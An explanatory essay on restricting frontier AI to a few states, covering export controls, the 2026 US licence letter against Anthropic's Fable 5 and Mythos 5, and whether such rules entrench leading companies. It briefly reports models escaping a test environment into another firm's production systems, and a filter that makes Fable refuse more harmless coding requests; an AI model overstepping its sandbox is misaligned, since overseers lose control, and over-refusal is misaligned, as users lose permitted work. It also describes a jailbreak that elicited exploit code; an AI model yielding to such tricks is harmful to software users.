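# National champion companies and the restriction of frontier AI to a few states

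## What does it mean to restrict frontier AI to a few states, and where do companies come in?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Some proposals would confine such models to a few states, much as nuclear nonproliferation lets a handful of states keep atomic weapons while the rest forgo them. A restriction regime is any set of rules that limits which states, and so which companies, may build, hold or use frontier AI.

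The nuclear comparison is imperfect because governments own the warheads, while private companies own the AI models, most of the computers that run them, and the revenue. A regime that selects certain states therefore also selects certain companies. Licensed companies are those the regime allows to build or sell frontier AI, whether by formal licence or informal approval. Some of them may also be national champions, which are companies that their home state favours because they serve national goals. The dispute is over how much of a regime's benefit goes to such companies.

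### Four things a regime can restrict

A developer makes a frontier model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. The finished weights are stored in a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy. The developer then runs the model in data centres and sells access through apps or a programming interface that lets customers' software send requests. A government can intervene at any of these points.

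The United States restricted chips first. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This is an export control, a law that lets foreigners receive goods, software or know-how only with government permission. Chips suit such a law because officials can count them, though Chinese companies have bought them through subsidiaries in third countries.

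Weights came next, in January 2025. Here the worry is theft, since one leak is permanent.

A government can also restrict access to a running model, which customers use remotely without holding the weights. American export law mostly did not regulate such use until June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its two most advanced models.

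Finally, a regime can restrict development itself by forbidding anyone outside the approved states to train a model above a certain size. Some treaty proposals would ban such training. Export controls only approximate a ban, by keeping foreign chip clusters too small to train such models.

These controls affect companies' finances differently. A chip control costs the chipmaker sales and may spare domestic developers some foreign competition. A control on model weights has little effect on a developer that already keeps its weights private and sells access. A control on access directly reduces that developer's foreign revenue. A ban on development elsewhere comes closest to granting a monopoly. The claim that restriction helps the companies is therefore too broad to test without specifying what the state restricts.

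### The safety case

There is a serious argument for restriction. A frontier model can do work that once took a team of skilled attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that models could give similar help to makers of chemical and biological weapons, and added that anyone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also warns of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers never intended, and of races, in which competition pushes developers to release models before testing them properly. Having fewer developers in fewer places leaves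 fewer sites to guard and fewer parties who must agree to slow down. It also gives governments time to study each generation of models before it spreads. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so a state that waits for proof before acting may be unable to undo the damage.

The safety case for restriction does not depend on wanting to enrich a company. But Grey and Segerie also list the concentration of power among AI's risks, so restricting AI to a few states adds to one of the risks they identify. A favoured company can also be a source of danger itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A rule about which states may build frontier AI would not have prevented this.

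### Where frontier AI comes from, and who owns it

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They say the two producers account for about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and for all fifty of the top-ranked models. Both figures come from an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index's August 2026 edition, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, repeats the 90 percent figure but uses the safer wording "virtually all" for the two countries' share of the top-ranked models.

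CNAS took the 90 percent figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI had estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the combined performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China 15 percent. The underlying database covered only some 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, though Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative. The figure is a reasonable estimate, but the data are now well over a year old, and Epoch AI has since retired the database.

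It also measures where the machines are, but who owns them matters more here. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent. A separate Epoch AI count of chip owners found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

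The leading developers form a partly different list. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest, and reports that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Often, then, one company develops a frontier model and another owns the data centre it runs on, and a restriction can favour one of them without favouring the other.

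### The claim in four steps

The charge against restriction regimes runs as follows.

1. Companies, not states, build frontier AI.
2. Restriction removes rivals of the companies that keep permission.
3. Those companies keep much of the resulting capability and profit.
4. People abroad bear the consequences and have no say in them.

Each step needs its own evidence, and some could hold while others fail.

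Ownership records mostly establish who builds frontier AI systems, and in the United States it is clearly companies. China's best-known models also come from companies, such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Evidence against the claim that companies, rather than states, build these systems would include a state laboratory at the frontier, or proof that a government directs its nominally private developers so closely that the distinction between company and state means little.

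It is much harder to show that restriction removes rivals, because this requires a comparison with a world that had no restriction. Good evidence would be a developer with money, staff and chips on order that gave up when a rule took effect. If the leaders were just as far ahead before the rule, that would be evidence against the claim. The projects of dependent states provide little evidence for it so far. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with government-backed AI projects, but finds that every model they have trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

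Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network with 32 steps to complete. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It trails them but is close enough to compete for many customers. A regime would therefore remove real competition if it shut out such models, but very little if it only stopped small national projects.

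A restriction may let licensed companies earn monopoly rent, meaning profit above the competitive level that comes from limited supply. If it does, prices and margins should rise after the restriction by more than costs or better products can explain, and the licensed companies should collect the gain rather than the chipmakers, cloud owners or tax authorities. There are reasons to doubt that this would happen. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings, and cite the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that the industry had no moat, meaning no lasting barrier against rivals. Licensed companies may also compete hard with one another. Capability is separate from profit, however, since a company could lose money every year and still be one of three or four organisations in the world with a certain kind of model.

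When Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users in June 2026, it switched the two models off for everyone, and businesses in allied countries lost a working service without notice or a contractual remedy. Such effects on people abroad are easy to document. The claim that they have "no say" is stronger, and it would be false if foreign courts, regulators, contracts or governments could in practice change a company's conduct or make it pay compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the two producer states rely on foreign suppliers for advanced chipmaking, including Taiwan's factories. This gives some states something to bargain with, but most have nothing comparable.

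If the evidence supports everything except the claim that restriction removes rivals, power would still lie with a few companies that foreigners cannot hold accountable. But restriction would not be the cause, and lifting it would not solve the problem.

### How a rule about states became permits for firms

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (the *Framework* quoted above) is the most detailed attempt so far to sort countries by their access to frontier AI. It created three tiers. The middle tier covered about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

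| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the recipient certifies compliance | No licence, subject to security measures |
| Middle | Most other countries | Quotas, or a permit for an approved company | Presumption of denial, unless the recipient's parent company has its headquarters in a partner country |
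| Barred | States under US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It placed no new limits on access through apps and programming interfaces. An American developer could therefore keep selling access to its best model to customers in the middle tier, though they could not hold the weights themselves.

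The Bureau's rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, including allies, and then made exceptions. Because most buyers of these chips are companies, the exceptions depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A data centre in Australia got no exemption if its parent company was based in a middle-tier state. An American company kept its home state's status abroad, so it could store its most advanced model weights in its own facility in a middle-tier country, while a local firm that applied to do the same could expect a refusal.

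A "validated end user" is a company that the government vets once and lists by name, after which it can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule split this status into universal and national permits. Companies from partner countries could apply for a universal permit, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the barred tier. A company with this permit could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. National permits were open to companies from both the partner countries and the middle tier, with a fixed ceiling for each company in each country.

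The surest way for a middle-tier country to obtain a large cluster was to host, or produce, a company that Washington had approved. Under ordinary licences, such a country could import chips with a combined rating of 790 million units of processing performance over the three years to the end of 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each, and the quota could double if the country's government gave security assurances. A single company with a national permit could hold 5,064 million units there by 2027, more than six times the country's basic quota, and its chips did not count against that quota. Under a universal permit, the allowance grew with the number of chips the company owned, so a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could place 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country.

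The owner of the chips had to apply for the permit. For developers that rent their computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, this meant the cloud partner had to apply, so the permits favoured large cloud companies more directly than model-makers. Applicants also needed a record of running large data centres securely or, if they had none, a credible plan for doing so. This favoured established operators but did not entirely exclude new ones.

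The Bureau had security reasons for the rule. A few vetted operators are easier to watch than thousands of separate shipments, and the Bureau set the national ceilings about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It also exempted small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. But in the same document, the Bureau treats American technological leadership as a national security interest in its own right, and reasons that US developers may need large clusters abroad to keep it. On that view, one purpose of the rule was to give American firms a commercial advantage.

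Nobody knows how the permits would have worked, because in May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the administration told enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The permit guidelines were still in a copy of the federal regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, in August 2026.

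## Which companies gained and which lost when the United States restricted frontier models in 2026?

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect, so it favoured no company. In 2026 the United States restricted frontier models by lighter means: a letter to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI, and a review procedure that the White House has declined to publish. Although the only formal ban lasted 18 days, it is the first direct test of whether restricting a frontier model helps the companies that keep permission. The early evidence is against that idea, because the ban fell on one of the leading developers.

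### From Project Glasswing to the shutdown

Anthropic alone drew up the first list of privileged users. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Only members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. The members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Officials now call such organisations trusted partners, meaning that they have approval to use a frontier model before, or instead of, the general public.

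On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the government a part in choosing developers' trusted partners. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select the partners. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it.

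The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as the wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves.

Anthropic released its next two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

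On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed on sale.

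It is doubtful that the jailbreak justified the ban. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It later reran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could produce it, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but if it is right, foreigners cut off by the ban could still do this particular task with a Chinese model. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, since Anthropic itself describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

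The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The exemption covered organisations on a list attached to the letter granting it, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models by letter (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with an extra filter, which by Anthropic's count blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. With the filter, Fable 5 also refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

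### Is using a model an export?

American export controls usually start from public lists, which tell every seller of a given product that it needs a licence. With an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and that they concern specific counterparties. Lutnick used one to restrict dealings with every foreigner in the world.

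He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the stated risk had some factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

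The harder problem is whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". Shipping something abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country and calls a "deemed export". Both require a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users send requests and receive answers, while the weights, architecture and source code stay with the company. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and its Diffusion Rule had controlled weights but not remote use.

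The government's answer is that access gradually leaks the technology through distillation, in which someone uses a model's replies to many questions to train another model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that a patient engineer can recover source code from object code, the form of a program that computers execute, yet the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is a good one, but it does not settle the argument, because Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities through distillation.

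Other lawyers thought it more likely that the department had the power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information someone needs to build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and not their answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein called the authority plausible and the facts murky. Mayer Brown mentions a bill before Congress as a point against the department. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate remote access, and it would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

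Members of Congress also raised a procedural complaint, asking on 18 June whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

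Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the department on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Anthropic itself did not sue. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, so the case may well end without a ruling on the merits. Until a court issues one, a commerce secretary can plausibly threaten to send another letter.

### OpenAI's preview

The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but sent no letter. OpenAI had planned to release the model without restrictions and then held back, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became available again to approved Americans, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations with government approval, a figure from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. To vet the organisations, OpenAI sent names to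 the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

OpenAI complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement kept its best tools from "global partners who need them", and said it should not become the "long-term default". The company accepted it because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It had also just seen a rival lose two products overnight. The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

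Customers' access to the three models changed as follows.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | A small group of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 approved organisations |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved partners, US organisations first | Approved organisations |
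| 9 July | Everyone | Approved partners | Everyone |

### The framework that few people have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with companies in Washington on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with various smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that the White House would share the details only with companies that take part.

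Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on several people briefed on the White House meetings, reported some of the framework's contents anyway. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

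In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) summarises their argument that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without seeing it. The paper adds, citing Semafor, that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. This does not fully match Forlini's account, in which smaller companies were included. Probably a few were and most were not. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that the White House still had not published the framework by 13 October.

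### Britain loses its early look, and perhaps regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and it helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In early September, Anthropic declined to give it a new model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to secure American systems before any partner saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI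 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters relayed the report in a story published by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reversal is likely, but the evidence for it is one newspaper's reporting. It would also be easy to undo, since the White House had only made a request and could make it again.

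Foreign customers have been able to buy Fable 5 since 1 July and GPT-5.6 since 9 July on the same terms as Americans. It is still unclear whether a foreign government can get early access as a trusted partner under the framework, or whether the framework stops developers from sharing models early with one.

### Gains and losses, company by company

Anthropic was hurt most. It lost its best product three days after launch, while it was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. Bove notes that investors now have to consider that the government can switch off the company's models. To get them back, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, a significant allocation of computing power, and notice of serious jailbreaks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that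 Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases in the same letter that restored access to Mythos.

In return for its concessions, Anthropic got a chance to shape how governments judge jailbreaks. It is drafting a scale for their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks that ability covers, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. Anthropic says this would partly address governments' lack of an agreed standard for when to act. If officials adopt the scale, four large companies will have helped write the test for when a government should take a product off the market. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, which would require its competitors to make similar concessions.

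OpenAI's gains and losses were closer to even. For two weeks Anthropic, its strongest rival, had no flagship on sale, and GPT-5.5 was an obvious substitute. Some customers must have switched, though the number is unknown, and those who stayed with Anthropic still had its older Opus 4.8. OpenAI then lost 13 days of general sales of GPT-5.6. Google may have done better than either company. It showed officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July and had no shutdown comparable to Anthropic's.

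Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and Mayer Brown, citing public reports, traces the letter to an unnamed American company that approached senior officials. But Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the ban removed one of its own offerings, which counts against the idea that it set out to hurt a competitor. The precedent should still worry the industry. One company's private report was enough to remove another company's product from the world market within three days of launch, without a hearing, and the next company to make such a report might have no sales of its own to lose.

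The trusted partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before anyone else, a clear but brief advantage. There is a good defensive reason for early access, since a power company and its customers are safer if it can look for its own weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that officials should help to get such tools. But the same model also writes ordinary software faster, and no published rule sets out who qualifies. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the hypothetical possibility that a president could approve one political party before an election and refuse the other, which no publicly known safeguard would prevent.

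Small and open-weight developers kept their freedom but lost information. An open-weight developer does not have to wait 30 days, and Axios reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open models, was at the August meeting. A small developer of closed models has more reason to complain. It may not know how good its next model can be before it needs a secure facility and a month's delay, and those requirements are a heavier burden for a company with one product. The order lets it ask the government whether a particular model is covered, but it cannot plan around a threshold it has never seen.

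After Anthropic, foreign customers lost the most. American customers also lost Fable 5, but the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. When the licence requirement ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working out with the government which of its other partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5 back, even though it was no longer legally required to do so.

CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the ban hurt the people who defend computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes how the shutdown also set off calls for technological sovereignty. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks Europeans are mistaking a security measure, whether or not it was sound, for a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about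 the motive, but European customers who lost the service have learned that Washington can cut it off.

### Did the state discipline the companies or favour them?

The White House formally denies that it licenses anything. Section 3(c) of Trump's order says that the section should not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. The June letter does not strictly contradict this, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only its own section, the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and Lutnick relied on export law. These limits also make the denial weaker than it seems. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, which is a fair description of the summer of 2026. OpenAI waited for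 approval and released its model the day after receiving it. OpenAI is therefore a licensed company under the definition used here, which includes informal approval.

One reading of these months is that the state brought the companies under its control. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, saw power moving from the technology giants to the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the directive as a demonstration of how much control Washington can exert over any AI developer. Anthropic thought the order was baseless but obeyed it within hours. In October the administration went further and told developers that they must report security incidents. Some observers suspect that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute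 over military use. If they are right, the state was choosing among incumbents rather than favouring them all.

The coalition believes secrecy favours companies that already work with the government. The Commerce Department's testing centre had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for some time, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These five companies know the officials, have staff for the reviews and can learn the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a drawback of taking part, which is that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data. A large company can handle such questions more easily than a new one can.

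Both readings can be true, but there is more evidence that the government disciplined the leading companies than that it favoured them. Two products were withdrawn, a third was delayed, and the companies made a list of concessions. The case for favouritism so far rests mostly on how the restrictions are structured. None of the 2026 measures forbade a smaller rival to build or sell a model, and the only developers they visibly held back were Anthropic and OpenAI. If secrecy protects those two companies, it does so at the expense of developers that have not yet reached the frontier. The proof would be a model that such a developer dropped or delayed because it could not find out the rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials are left with emergency controls and private pressure because they lack a standard process and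 proportionate remedies. When officials rely on private pressure, companies with contacts in Washington have a considerable advantage.

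## Do restrictions protect the leading companies from competition, or were they already ahead?

The American restrictions of 2026 hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, more than they visibly hurt any smaller company. Over time, similar rules could still protect both companies if their rivals find compliance harder. The rules could also make little difference, because a frontier model is so expensive to build that few companies would try anyway.

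### Three ways a rule can become a moat

Complying with a rule often costs about the same however much a company sells, so a rule can hurt small companies more than large ones even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a licence requires every developer to run a secure test facility and employ a compliance team, at $30 million a year. A large developer has annual sales of $30 billion, a small one has $60 million, and each keeps 20 percent of its sales as profit before this expense. The rule cuts the large developer's profit from $6 billion to $5.97 billion, while the small developer goes from a $12 million profit to an $18 million loss. At that margin, a company needs $150 million in sales to pay for compliance.

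A leading company may want a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs can be far cheaper. If another serious competitor would force a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue to cut its prices by 1 percent, the developer would lose about $300 million a year. It would therefore gain from a rule that cost it $30 million and kept the competitor away. The rule can help the developer even if the competitor stays in the market, because higher costs leave the competitor less room to undercut the developer.

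In his theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He also explained why an industry would ask for control over who may enter rather than for money. A growing number of rivals will share any subsidy until little is left for each, unless something such as a licence limits who can receive it.

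A well-known weakness of Stigler's theory is that industries often fight new regulation. An essay in ProMarket (2021) concludes that the theory is a poor guide to why regulation begins but more useful for understanding what happens afterwards. That fits the events of 2026. Anthropic did not ask for the June ban, but afterwards it began helping to write the standard officials may use to judge jailbreaks.

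### The licensing debate since 2023

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that nonproliferation benefits only incumbents, because it leaves a handful of companies able to build the best models. They also thought this concentration would be dangerous in itself. Thousands of applications that run on one model share its security flaws, and if many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

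Their other objection was that licensing would not work. Someone with bad intentions can train a model without a licence, and as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres to detect it. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open models when they wrote, took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia chips. They put its cost at under $1 million, which is about right at the lowest Amazon rental price they list, but at the highest price it would be $2.3 million.

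These two objections are in some tension. If falling costs soon let almost anyone build a given model, a licence protects no company for long. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) has the same difficulty, since it warns that limits on access concentrate power in a few companies but expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. The objections are compatible only if the licensed companies keep improving their models. The leaders may be selling a better model by the time outsiders can afford to build last year's, and a licence could stop law-abiding challengers from reaching the frontier even while older abilities spread.

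A size threshold as high as the Diffusion Rule's would have exempted far more than the small firms that such thresholds are usually said to spare. OpenAI and others proposed requiring licences only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights set that threshold at 10^26 operations. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model of January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a seventeenth of that amount. GPT-5 is also below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^25, although Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative.

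Thresholds largely resolve the problem of fixed costs. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run can afford $30 million for compliance, which adds 3 percent to the cost. Thresholds help less with delay, and they don't help with refusal, because a company can't overturn an official's decision by spending more. Companies also can't plan around thresholds they can't read, which is a problem with the White House framework because it is unpublished.

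The leading companies have not lobbied consistently for licences. OpenAI favoured them in 2023, but in 2026 it objected to government-approved customer lists as a lasting arrangement. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reversed the company's position in June 2026 and endorsed binding tests before release, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, with government power to block unsafe models. Days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's own models. A company that wanted only protection would be taking a large risk by asking for that power. But a leader that expects to pass the tests more easily than its rivals could sincerely want them for safety and still gain an advantage from them.

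### What happened after Europe's data protection law

No frontier licence has lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition, but economists have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. The GDPR was not designed to favour large companies. It restricts the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue.

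*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. The sample combined the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of more than 27,000 sites without duplicates. Software opened each home page as if from France and recorded which suppliers' servers the page contacted. It ran 14 times, from two days before the GDPR's May 2018 deadline until December.

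A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, or by 15 percent. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, largely because of Google and Facebook. But the two companies did not necessarily gain business. Johnson told AdExchanger that their relative position was stronger in a market that had shrunk for everyone.

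By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration had jumped by 25 percent and was still 6 percent above its starting point. Regulators had criticised advertising suppliers most, though they issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study has no control group, because the law also affected sites outside Europe, and it has only one measurement from before the deadline. Sites had also been adding suppliers for years, so the slow recovery may not mean that the law's effect faded. The sudden drop is stronger evidence that the law had an effect.

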